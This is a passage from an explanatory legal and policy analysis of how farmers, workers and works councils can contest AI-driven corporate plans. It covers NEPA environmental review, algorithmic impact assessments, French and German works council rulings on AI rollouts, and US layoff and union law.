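Officials can also learn less from the number of objections than they used to. When writing a letter took an evening, a thousand letters showed that a thousand people cared quite a lot. Counts can also be wrong. Until September 2026, anyone submitting a comment on the US government's website for proposed rules could claim that an attached file represented up to 999,999 people. Marcum and Haddad tested this, and the total for one proposal rose from 310 to over a million (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Journalists had reported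 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about 164,000. Kaminski and Malgieri's idea of a review that starts after a certain number of complaints would be easy to abuse unless somebody checked who was complaining.

*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) explains that American law does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and focuses on the substance of distinct arguments. Under that approach, 20,000 copies of an email count for little more than one. This works well for a technical mistake in the river forecast, which one person can point out for everyone. It works less well for showing the scale of the harm, because officials need to know whether a plan would ruin 20 farms or 2,000.

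A California bill introduced in February 2026, SB 1159, would let public bodies ignore comments generated by AI. It is reasonable to ignore a comment with no person behind it. But a farmer who writes poorly, or who speaks the language of the country across the border, may need AI to write a clear letter about a real loss. Public bodies would do better to check that the sender exists and agrees with the letter than to investigate who drafted it.

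Checks put some people off objecting, especially if they have to hand over personal details. A farmers' association could do much of the checking instead. It could submit one objection with a list of the farmers who had signed it and the losses each expected, and the regulator could phone a random sample. Farmers who disagreed with the association would still need to be able to write to the regulator themselves.

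## Reviewing a plan's effects before it is approved

The farmers can object more effectively if somebody has studied the river before the company changes its flow. Environmental law has required such studies for longer than any other field of law has. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to examine the likely effects of a project before they build, fund or approve it. More than 100 countries have passed similar laws.

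NEPA binds agencies rather than companies, so a private plan gets a review only if it needs federal money or permission. An American dam company would normally need a licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and it would have to ask for an amendment if its new release schedule broke the licence's terms. If the licence already let it hold back more meltwater, it could change the schedule without a review. The 120 job cuts would not trigger a review either, because NEPA is about the physical environment.

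### From screening to lawsuit

If the company does need an amendment, the agency first screens the request to decide how closely to examine it. Many routine actions fall under a categorical exclusion because the agency has already found that actions of that type rarely do much harm. If no exclusion applies, the agency can write an environmental assessment, a fairly short study of whether the effects might be significant. If they might be, it must prepare a full environmental impact statement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that about 95% of reviews were exclusions and fewer than 1% were full statements.

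For a full statement, the agency must next decide its scope. It publishes a notice and invites comments on which effects to study and which alternatives to compare, including leaving things as they are. This is probably the farmers' best opportunity. They could ask the agency to study a schedule that stores half as much water, an option the AI planner may never have shown the directors.

The agency then writes a draft statement or supervises the company that writes it. For most of NEPA's history, the public had at least 45 days to comment on the draft, and the agency had to respond to the substantive comments in its final statement. It could change the plan, improve the analysis or explain why a comment made no difference. At least 30 days after the final statement, the agency could issue its decision, with its reasons and a list of the alternatives it had considered, and anyone with standing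 could then sue.

Even a perfect review doesn't oblige the agency to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court established this in 1989 in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. Opponents feared the resort would harm the valley's air and mule deer. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing the damage, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to the summary in U.S. Reports, NEPA exists to prevent "uninformed" rather than "unwise" decisions. Justice Stevens wrote that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole deer herd, as long as it had studied the loss properly first.

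By the same reasoning, an agency could accurately predict that the dam plan would leave 2,000 farms dry and still approve it. The farmers get more from a review than from a chance to comment, because the agency has to commit to a forecast that they can check. But some other law, such as one that sets a minimum flow, would have to protect the water itself.

### How long reviews take and who challenges them

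The White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, found that full statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5 years. Final statements published from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. A minority of very large reviews raises both averages.

Few NEPA decisions end up in court. John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in a 2020 study that opponents filed about 115 NEPA lawsuits a year, or one for every 450 decisions. The rate is this low mainly because it includes many small, routine actions. Large energy projects are challenged far more often. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) cites a study by the research institute Resources for the Future, which found that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that completed full statements faced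 a court challenge.

The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for faster permitting, examined 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of all the cases and 71% of the cases about energy projects. Non-profit groups brought 72% of the cases, and ten organisations brought 35%. The typical plaintiff is therefore an organisation with its own lawyers rather than someone who lives beside the project.

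The agencies' success rate could mean that many of the suits are weak, or that agencies prepare carefully because they expect to be sued. The figures do not show which explanation matters more.

### Narrower reviews and weaker remedies

The Supreme Court made these suits harder to win in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal railway regulator's statement had more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court ruled that it had not properly examined the drilling the line would encourage or the refining of the oil elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by 8 votes to 0, according to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The Court held that the regulator did not have to study projects separate from the railway in time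 and place.

Courts must now defer to an agency's choices about the scope, alternatives and detail of its environmental review if those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness", as Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* explains. Even when a court finds a fault, it need not always set aside the approval while the agency fixes the review, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

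The farmers would have a better argument than the railway's opponents, because the dams themselves would take the water. They would find it harder to make the agency study the emissions from gas-fired power stations that would replace the missing hydropower in spring.

Courts are still deciding when an agency must do a review at all. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) describes a case from Guam, argued in October 2026, about whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit requires one. The decision could affect old dams and factories whose operators want to keep running them under new plans.

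In 2023 Congress limited most full environmental impact statements to 150 pages and two years of preparation. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that all agencies had followed for decades, so each agency now relies on its own procedures. Some of these, including the Interior Department's, no longer require a public comment period on a draft statement.

A much larger change came on 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Labour unions and the clean energy industry had supported the bill over the opposition of environmental and tribal groups, CBS News reported in *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* (2026).

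Opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue over a review, instead of up to six years. They must have raised the issue themselves during the comment period, and they must allege direct harm. A court that finds a review inadequate can only send it back to the agency for correction, and the project can proceed in the meantime. A possible NEPA violation is no longer enough on its own for a preliminary injunction. Most of these changes took effect immediately, but according to Joule Post, the rule about commenting covers only projects whose comment period falls after the signing.

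The Act also affects what a review contains. As introduced, it told agencies to consider only effects with a reasonably close causal link to the project and to exclude any that are speculative or separated from it by time or place, according to *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026). A farmer 200 kilometres downstream could argue that the river is a close enough link, though some of the wording would support the company. The environmental lawyer David Bookbinder points out in *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that agencies may also ignore research that appears after they announce a review. If a university published a better snowmelt model halfway through the review, the agency would not have to look at it.

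#### The dispute over unenforceable reviews

More than 50 legal scholars opposed the bill in a letter to senators. Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues objected in *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill left "No Remedy for a Proven Violation". Bookbinder made the same criticism in an earlier memo, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), and expected agencies to put as little effort as possible into reviews that could no longer endanger a project.

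Supporters reply that agencies still have to comply with other laws. C2ES Action, which backed the bill, commissioned a legal analysis from the law firm Arnold & Porter and included it in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (S. 5653)* (2026). The firm concluded that the bill left the remedies under permitting laws mostly unchanged. An agency that expects a suit under the Clean Water Act, for example, would still want a thorough study to defend its decision.

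That is a reasonable answer where another law protects the thing at risk. If the farmers' spring water has no other protection, they could win their case but receive the corrected study only after the fields have dried out.

Bookbinder's memo suggests that the change is less drastic than it sounds. Courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over poor reviews, because they expected the agency to reach the same decision after fixing the paperwork. Bookbinder also considers 150 days plenty of time for anyone who has followed the review. Limiting people to suing over issues they raised themselves is a more serious problem. If the seed merchant's comment mentions falling groundwater and the farmer's doesn't, the farmer can't sue over groundwater, even if the agency's answer to the merchant was plainly wrong.

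This rule could lengthen the process that the Act is meant to shorten. A cautious farmer would now raise every possible issue, and an AI tool could list fifty of them in a minute. The agency would learn more from a short letter saying which week in May the crop needs water than from such a list.

### Delay, paperwork and better plans

Some solid evidence supports the complaint about delay. According to Joule Post, Resources for the Future found that energy projects challenged in court took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 months for the others. But opponents probably challenge the largest and most contentious projects, which might have been slower anyway, so the lawsuits may not have caused the whole 15-month difference.

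Joule Post also cites the Breakthrough Institute's figure of 3.9 years as the average delay that litigation causes to an energy project. That overstates the delay, because the institute measured the time from a review's publication to the end of the appeal. A developer can often keep building during a lawsuit unless a judge orders it to stop. But banks may be unwilling to lend until the case is over, so the true delay is unlikely to be zero.

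Much of the time a plan spends awaiting approval has little to do with how deeply its effects are studied. In a 2022 analysis of about 41,000 Forest Service decisions, Ruple and two colleagues traced many delays to staff shortages, unstable budgets, slow responses from applicants and the requirements of other laws. They also found that simpler kinds of review were not always quicker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must pay for enough agency staff if it wants good permitting.

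There is less evidence about how reviews change plans, partly because an operator may drop its worst ideas before publishing anything. One well-documented case is Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In 1998 the Department of Energy published a draft statement on the laboratory's future operations, and commenters pointed out that it neglected the risk of wildfire. The department added a study of that risk, and the laboratory cleared trees around buildings that held radioactive waste, without anyone having to sue. In May 2000 a wildfire burned thousands of acres of the site but did not reach the waste.

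In a 2016 study of oil and gas projects in the Mountain West, Ruple and Mark Capone compared the companies' original proposals with the versions that the government approved after full statements. They found that the approved versions generally did less environmental damage. However, some companies may have asked for more than they wanted so that they could give it up later, and the study had no comparison group of similar projects without a review. It therefore supports the view that reviews reduce the harm from projects, but doesn't show by how much.

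A review is worth the delay only if it stops enough bad plans. Suppose that a bad five-year dam plan costs the valley €2 million a year more than the company gains, while a good one is worth €2 million a year more than it costs. A one-year review then loses €2 million for each good plan it delays and saves €10 million for each bad one it stops. Leaving aside the cost of the study, it breaks even if it stops one bad plan for every five good ones it delays. A review that only adds paperwork would not break even, and neither would a four-year review that stopped bad plans at the same rate.

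Agencies write hundreds of pages partly to survive lawsuits, but the threat of being sued also makes them take inconvenient comments seriously. The 2026 Act removes much of that threat. If agencies keep changing plans in response to comments, critics of NEPA litigation will have been largely right.

### Impact assessments for AI systems

In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* by Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. The paper proposed a version of this procedure for public agencies that buy or build automated systems. An agency would publish a list of its systems and assess each one for unfairness and other harms before using it. It would also invite public comments and let outside researchers examine the system. People could go to court or another oversight body if the agency ignored their concerns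 or did a poor assessment. Later laws have mostly adopted the self-assessment but left out the public's part.

*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, examines how such assessments would work inside companies. Selbst writes that they are meant to make developers think about harm while they can still change the design, and to create records that regulators and the public can learn from. He expects companies to weaken the first aim by turning the assessment into paperwork that protects them from liability. But the records could still be useful, especially while nobody knows enough to write detailed rules.

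Selbst's expectation seems realistic for the dam company, because its own staff would be assessing a plan its directors already like. Under NEPA, a public agency is at least responsible for the document, although some agencies want projects to go ahead as much as the developers do.

Smuha's 2021 work on harm to society addresses this weakness. Besides the wider standing discussed earlier, it calls for public oversight and independent monitoring of AI's effects on society. Monitoring would suit the dam plan well because a public gauge on the river could show whether the company's forecast was right.

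#### Canada's scoring system

Canada has required its federal departments to assess automated decision systems since 2020. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects, and the answers produce a score as a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25% puts the system at level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III, and anything higher at level IV. Higher levels bring stricter duties. At levels III and IV, for example, a person must make the final decision. Departments must publish the results before using the system.

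A second set of questions gives credit for precautions. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points on these questions, the tool cuts the system's impact score by 15%. A score of 55% would fall to about 47%, moving the system from level III to level II, where it may make final decisions without a person. Rewarding precautions makes sense, but the officials who want to use the system also answer the questions, and a few generous answers can remove an important safeguard.

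Scores like this also encourage people to treat what the form measures as all of the harm. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argued this in a 2021 paper on algorithmic impact assessments, warning that the "impacts" in an assessment can diverge from what people actually suffer. For example, Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias, but the tests did not answer the Participation Council's main objection.

#### Assessments under European law

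Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to assess any use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The organisation must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. It must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or their representatives, but only "where appropriate". It does not have to publish the assessment.

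Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which will apply from December 2027. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people might suffer and how humans will oversee the system. They must also explain what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain, and then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

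Affected people have almost no role in this assessment. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that operators should involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and give certain bodies six weeks to respond. The final article contains no such duty. The Act's preamble says only that operators could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. An operator can therefore complete the assessment without speaking to anyone the plan might affect.

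| Review | Who must carry it out | What outsiders can do | Would it cover the dam plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA statement | US federal agencies | Comment, and sue if they raised the issue and meet the standing rules | Yes, if the plan needs a federal permit and its effects may be significant |
| Canadian algorithmic assessment | Federal departments | Read the published results | No, because a private company runs the dams |
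| GDPR assessment | Organisations that use personal data in high-risk ways | Give their views if the organisation finds it appropriate | Only an AI ranking of workers |
| AI Act fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Nothing that the law guarantees | Not the water plan; perhaps an AI ranking of workers |

The AI Act's assessment does not cover the farmers. Article 27 requires it only for high-risk systems, which the planner may not be, and exempts those used for critical infrastructure, including water and electricity supply.

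#### Assessing the plan or the system

A gap would remain even if legislators removed these exemptions. The AI assessments mainly cover a system and how an organisation uses it, but a faultless planner can still produce a harmful plan. An environmental review instead examines how each schedule would affect the river.

European environmental law doesn't necessarily cover a change of operating schedule. EU countries must assess large dams before approving their construction. But in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about Brussels airport, that renewing an existing operating permit is not a "project" requiring assessment if it involves no works that physically alter the site. A dam operator that changes only the times it opens the gates could probably rely on that ruling. AI planners often recommend this sort of change, since they can find extra revenue in existing dams, warehouses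 or hospitals without building anything. A law written for AI-driven plans should make review depend on the size of the likely harm, whether or not the plan involves construction.

Comparing alternatives is the part of environmental review most worth copying, and an AI planner makes it cheaper. Once engineers have set up a model of the river, they can probably test 20 schedules for little more money than one. An agency could require the company to publish how much power, water and money each schedule would bring to each group, and let the farmers add a few schedules. An independent engineer would have to check the forecasts, because an error in the model could affect all of them.

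A plan that is revised weekly needs a different kind of review. American agencies already write programmatic reviews, which cover a whole programme once so that later decisions can rely on them. For the dams, such a review could set the lowest acceptable flow for each week of spring. The planner could adjust the gates freely as long as the flow stayed at or above that level, and the company would need a new review before letting the river fall below it.

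## What workers can stop

Environmental reviews leave out the 120 maintenance jobs. The workers may still have more power over the dam plan than the farmers, because employment law often gives workers a works council. German works councils can block some uses of AI, and French ones can delay them. In the United States, workers' power depends mostly on whether they have a union.

### The French duty to consult

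French companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult their works council before introducing new technology. They must also consult it on changes to the number of jobs, working conditions and the general running of the company. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) quotes the rules. The council must receive precise written information and enough time to study it before giving an opinion, and the employer must then explain how it has responded.

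The employer doesn't have to follow the council's opinion. Unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, the council normally has one month to give it, or two if it appoints an expert. If the council says nothing by then, its silence legally counts as a negative opinion, and the employer can go ahead.

If an employer skips the consultation, the works council can ask a judge for an urgent order to end an obvious breach of the law. The council does not have to prove that the AI tool is harmful or that money could not repair the damage later. French judges have decided a series of such cases since early 2025.

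| Court and date | AI tool or plan | What the judge decided |
|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Several AI applications in a pilot phase | Suspended until the consultation ended |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Writing and transcription tools at a trade press publisher | Suspended until the consultation ended, though working groups on AI could continue |
| Paris, September 2025 | A generative AI platform and an updated staff chatbot at the broadcaster France Télévisions | Platform suspended until the consultation ended, chatbot allowed |
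| Nanterre, January 2026 | Two programs for recording employees' skills at the software company CS Group | Suspended until the consultation ended |
| Paris, February 2026 | A trial of Microsoft's assistant Copilot | No consultation needed |
| Créteil, September 2026 | A publisher's plan to replace sub-editors with AI | Reorganisation and eight dismissals suspended, tests ordered |

#### When a trial counts as a rollout

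In the Nanterre case of February 2025, the company said it was only experimenting. It had told its works council about the applications in January 2024 but did not open a consultation until September, after the council had sued. Employees then used the applications before the council had given its opinion. The judge called this a first rollout, according to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

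The Copilot trial was different because it was for volunteers and would last four months, and the employer had not decided what to do afterwards. The works council had appointed an expert, arguing that Copilot would significantly change working conditions. The judge found no such change, because Copilot was not meant for particular tasks or posts and the feared job losses were hypothetical. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation* accepts that a council could demand a consultation if a trial dragged on. Without that limit, an employer could call any rollout a trial.

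#### What counts as new technology

The Créteil judge was the first to hold expressly that AI is a new technology under this rule, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*. The publisher's tools could polish an article's style, summarise text and turn a recording into an article, so they were likely to change how journalists worked.

In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal took a similarly broad view of what counts as new technology, in a case about a specialist media company. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) explains that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere. AI still counted as new in this case even though some employees had already been using it on their own initiative.

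France Télévisions lost in court over its MedIAGen platform but won over its chatbot. MedIAGen gave staff secure access to generative AI and let them build assistants for routine tasks. About 800 people had used it since 2024, and the broadcaster wanted to offer it to all staff. Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) acknowledges that nobody yet knew exactly how the platform would affect jobs. In ruling against the broadcaster on MedIAGen, the judge relied on the planned access for the whole workforce and on the broadcaster's own documents, which listed greater efficiency among the platform's aims.

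The chatbot answered employees' questions about matters such as leave. The council had been consulted on the first version in 2022. The new version used a large language model, but the judge found that the update mainly added topics and documents. The council feared that wrong answers could lead employees to give up their rights. The judge replied that the old version had also been wrong about 15% of the time.

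CS Group had a similar defence, since its old program for recording skills already used AI and the new ones did little more. But only two business units had used the old program, and managers had not relied on it in annual reviews. The new programs would cover every employee and feed into reviews, training and project staffing. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* objects that a council can apparently now be consulted about new technology even when the technology is not new. The judge's approach is still sensible, because a change in how managers use a program can matter more to employees than a change in its code.

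The two Paris rulings are harder to reconcile. MedIAGen, like Copilot, was optional and had uncertain effects. In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle : le forçage de la consultation du CSE*, the law professor Grégoire Loiseau argues that the MedIAGen judge ordered a consultation on a mere suspicion of risk. He would require the council to describe a foreseeable effect on employees first. This requirement is reasonable if the tool has been in use for months, as MedIAGen had. Before launch, it would favour the employer, which knows far more about the tool than the council does.

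#### How much time a council gains

On 17 September 2025, CS Group's works council asked for a consultation. If the company had agreed that day, the consultation could have ended by mid-November, even with an expert involved. The company refused, then paused the rollout while it waited for the judge's order, which came on 29 January 2026. Its refusal caused most of the delay of more than four months before the consultation began.

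A company that disobeys these orders risks daily fines. CS Group risked €500 a day for up to 90 days on each of two orders, one to consult and one to suspend the programs, for a maximum of €90,000. A company with 2,241 employees could probably afford that, though it might then face a larger fine. France Télévisions risked €1,500 a day for up to six months on each order.

Once an employer consults the council, the council can only make requests. In May 2026 the council at France 3, a France Télévisions channel, discussed Overdrive, a system that lets fewer people run a studio control room. All 24 voting members backed a resolution asking for guaranteed staffing, a formal way to report problems and regular crisis drills, according to a document published by the union SUD FTV (2026). Management could refuse every request if it gave reasons.

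These requests may still improve a plan, because the people who run a control room know what can go wrong in it. Unions have also started using the court rulings as leverage. In September 2026 a managers' union at RATP, which runs the Paris metro, filed a formal alert over what it called a failure to consult on AI. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reports that the alert obliged management to meet the union within five working days.

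### The plan to replace sub-editors

The Créteil ruling of September 2026 did more than enforce a consultation. In May, the publisher Infopro Digital had announced that it would replace all 19 sub-editors across its 26 publications with AI. Sub-editors correct, check and lay out articles. Boursorama's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* (2026) reports that eight of them worked for Gisi, a subsidiary whose titles include L'Usine nouvelle and LSA.

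Gisi's works council went to court in July, arguing that the reorganisation put employees' health and safety at risk. The company had not simulated the AI's use in real conditions, measured how much work would pass to other staff, or studied each publication separately. Management accepted that people would have to check the AI's output. The council's expert warned of overwork and lower quality.

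The judge suspended Gisi's reorganisation and the eight dismissals, according to Paquette (2026), in *LSA, l’Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l’IA*. Gisi must produce trial issues to find out what share of the sub-editors' tasks the AI can do. If it disobeys, it faces a penalty of €8,000 a day for up to three months, or at most about €720,000 in total. The judge refused the council's claim for damages.

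This resembles an environmental review for jobs, because the publisher has to test its forecast before a mistake can hurt anyone. There was some reason to doubt the forecast. Bouvines (2026), in *A Infopro, l’IA serait génératrice de chômage*, reports that management opened a redundancy plan before demonstrating the tool. A union delegate who watched the demonstration said the AI's rewrite made an article longer and its fact-check only highlighted the facts. This is weak evidence of how well the tool will work, because the delegate opposed the plan and the tool was still being tested.

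The ruling does not protect the eight jobs for good, because Gisi can return with a better-supported plan if the trial issues show that the AI can do most of the work. A court in Hangzhou, China, gave stronger protection to a worker who had checked the quality of an AI system's answers to customers until another AI system took over the job. The court held that the company could not dismiss the worker for that reason, as franceinfo's *En Chine, une entreprise vient d'être condamnée pour avoir remplacé un employé* (2026) reports. That rule concerns the grounds for a dismissal, so it helps people who have already lost their jobs but gives them no say in the plan.

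A French dam company would have to consult its works council about the 120 job cuts, and probably about the new release schedule, because the schedule would change how the whole company runs. The Labour Code also requires employers to consult on the environmental consequences of such measures. The council might therefore learn months before the farmers that fields will go dry. It would have no duty to warn them, and employees whose wages depend on winter power sales might not want to.

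### When a German works council must agree

In Germany an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces a technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Works Constitution Act refers to systems "designed" for monitoring, but the Federal Labour Court has long held that the capacity to monitor is enough, whatever the employer intends. In 2016 the court applied the rule to a blood donation service's Facebook page, because visitors could post comments about individual employees.

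Most workplace AI systems record who used them and when, so the rule covers many of them, but not all. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. The employer could not see those accounts, so it could not use them to monitor anyone.

Employers also need the council's agreement to guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. Since 2021 the Act has stated that this applies even if AI helps to draw up the guidelines. A points system for a single round of redundancies counts as a guideline, so the dam company could not use an AI ranking to pick the 120 workers without the council's agreement. The 2021 amendment also entitles a council to an expert, at the employer's expense, when it has to assess AI.

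If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, whom the labour court appoints if the sides cannot agree on one. The chair votes only in a second round, held if the first produces no majority. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement and binds both sides. For example, it might allow a tool but forbid managers to use its data to discipline anyone. Either side can ask a court to overturn the decision, but the court will not do so merely because it has a different view of what would be fair.

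The employer has to wait for the board's decision, and a court can order it to stop if it goes ahead without one. A German council can therefore do more than a French one, because a French employer can listen to the council's objections and then proceed anyway. But the German council cannot insist on its own terms, since the board may decide against it. Employers complain that councils sometimes use their consent to software to bargain for something unrelated.

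The council has less power over the number of jobs. The company must negotiate with it over whether and how to make large cuts. The conciliation board cannot forbid the cuts, but it can impose a social plan, usually severance payments. A common formula is half a month's pay for each year of service. If the 120 dam workers earned €4,000 a month and had worked there for ten years on average, the company would owe them €2.4 million. That cost might persuade the company to cut fewer jobs.

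These powers would not help a works council that objected to the dry fields. A planner that only calculates water levels does not monitor employees, so the company could introduce it without the council's agreement. If the planner also logged which engineer overruled its advice, the company would need that agreement, but the council would still have no right to decide how much water the farmers get.

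### The Meta layoffs case

The Meta employees who sued in July 2026 had no works council that could demand information before the company chose whom to lay off. Their case appears to be the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs, according to Carrier Management (2026). The 26 plaintiffs describe several AI systems, including one that allegedly scored productivity from keystrokes, screen content and messages. They say these systems kept scoring people on approved leave, whose scores fell as a result.

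Meta replied that people had made every decision. In *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026), a company official lists the criteria as job level, past performance ratings, length of service, location and skills, among others. But the plaintiffs also allege that performance reviews depended partly on how much people used AI. Both accounts could therefore be largely true, because managers might have chosen every name themselves using ratings that the AI systems had already affected.

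Judge Orrick refused the emergency order on 17 July. He found serious questions about the merits but reasoned that compensation could later make up for lost pay, health cover and shares. Four plaintiffs on work visas had a better argument, since they had only 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick asked for more information about them.

BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026) reports that the judge also observed that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". They had to ask for the order before they could get the evidence they needed of how Meta had used the systems. In France, employers must tell the works council about automated personnel systems before introducing them.

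The plaintiffs had also agreed to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. Most American workers have signed similar agreements. Each person must bring a separate claim, and the evidence is confidential, so a worker who proved that Meta's scoring was biased could not share the proof with colleagues. On 24 August Orrick said that the plaintiffs were unlikely to win a preliminary injunction and that their claims probably belonged in arbitration (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

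American judges do stop layoffs when a law clearly forbids them. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Paused Again by California Judge* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Judge Susan Illston reversed the layoffs of at least 500 federal employees because Congress had just passed a law against them. The Meta plaintiffs could cite laws against discrimination, but they first had to prove that Meta had discriminated.

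US law generally requires employers with at least 100 full-time employees to announce a mass layoff 60 days ahead. A layoff of fewer than 500 people counts only if it affects at least 50 people and a third of the workforce at one site. Even if the dam company's 400 maintenance workers were the only people at one site, cutting 120 of them would affect only 30% of the workforce there, so the company might not have to give notice.

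### A union contract that bans full automation

American employers with a unionised workforce must bargain over wages and working conditions. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that this duty does not cover a decision to close part of a business for purely economic reasons, though the employer must bargain over the effects on employees. A union that wants a say in automation therefore usually has to negotiate for it in a contract, and only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union.

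The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US east and Gulf coasts, has won a contract that limits automation. Its members went on strike for three days in October 2024 and ratified the contract in February 2025. It runs until September 2030 and raises wages by 62%. It bars fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers can introduce semi-automated cranes, but they have to agree on staffing with the union and protect jobs.

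This power is much stronger than consultation because the employers cannot override it on their own while the contract lasts. The dockworkers won it because a strike could close dozens of ports and disrupt trade across the country. The dam company's maintenance workers might have similar leverage if nobody else could keep the turbines running, but office staff whose work an AI system can already do would have much less.

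A power that protects one group of third parties can also harm another. Employers and dockworkers negotiated the contract between themselves. Importers and their customers took no part, but they may pay more for shipping as a result of the contract.

### Platform workers in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets rules on using AI to manage one group of workers, those who find work through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

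The directive forbids platforms to suspend or close someone's account, or end their contract, without a human decision. A worker can ask for a written explanation and a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it can no longer do so. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or their private conversations.

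Platforms must also inform and consult the representatives of employed workers before introducing automated monitoring or decision-making systems, or substantially changing how they use them. CMS suggests this could be a model for the French rules on updates, because small improvements would not require a new consultation. If a platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it must pay a reasonable fee for an expert to advise the workers' representatives.

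These rights resemble those of a French works council and do not include a veto over a new system. The directive does not apply to the dam company, even if the company uses an AI system to assign jobs to its maintenance crews.

### Refusing dangerous work

A worker can sometimes stop part of a plan without waiting for a council, a union or a judge. Under a 1989 EU directive, employers may not punish workers who leave their posts because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. French law protects workers who reasonably believe they face such a danger, even if they are wrong.

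American law sets stricter conditions for refusing work. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory refused to climb onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands on their files. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that protects such refusals. The rule applies only if the worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative, and has too little time to call in an inspector. Where possible, the worker must first have asked the employer to fix the danger.

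In Australia, trained health and safety representatives can tell a group of colleagues to stop work if those colleagues face a serious and immediate risk. This helps people who would be afraid to refuse alone. The representatives normally have to consult the employer first.

These rights could matter to the 280 workers who remain at the dams. If the planner assigned one person to a gate repair that used to need two, that person might lawfully refuse. Enough refusals could force the company to hire people back. But the danger has to be immediate, so the workers could not refuse to operate the new schedule on the grounds that it would dry out the farms or that a smaller crew might miss a crack next year.

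### Whether these powers slow technology down

Works councils seem to have only modest effects on whether companies adopt new technology. In a 2019 study using a 2016 survey of German workplaces, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes found that those with a works council had somewhat less digital technology than comparable ones without. The pattern reversed where many employees did physically demanding jobs, perhaps because councils there welcomed machines that reduced physical strain.

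Belloc, Burdin and Landini later studied workplaces across Europe and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use advanced technologies such as robots and data analysis. Representatives may persuade employees to accept a new system, or insist on training that makes it more useful. But companies that invest heavily may also be more likely to have active representatives. Both studies use data from before generative AI was common, so they may not predict how a council would respond to a system that could replace a whole department.

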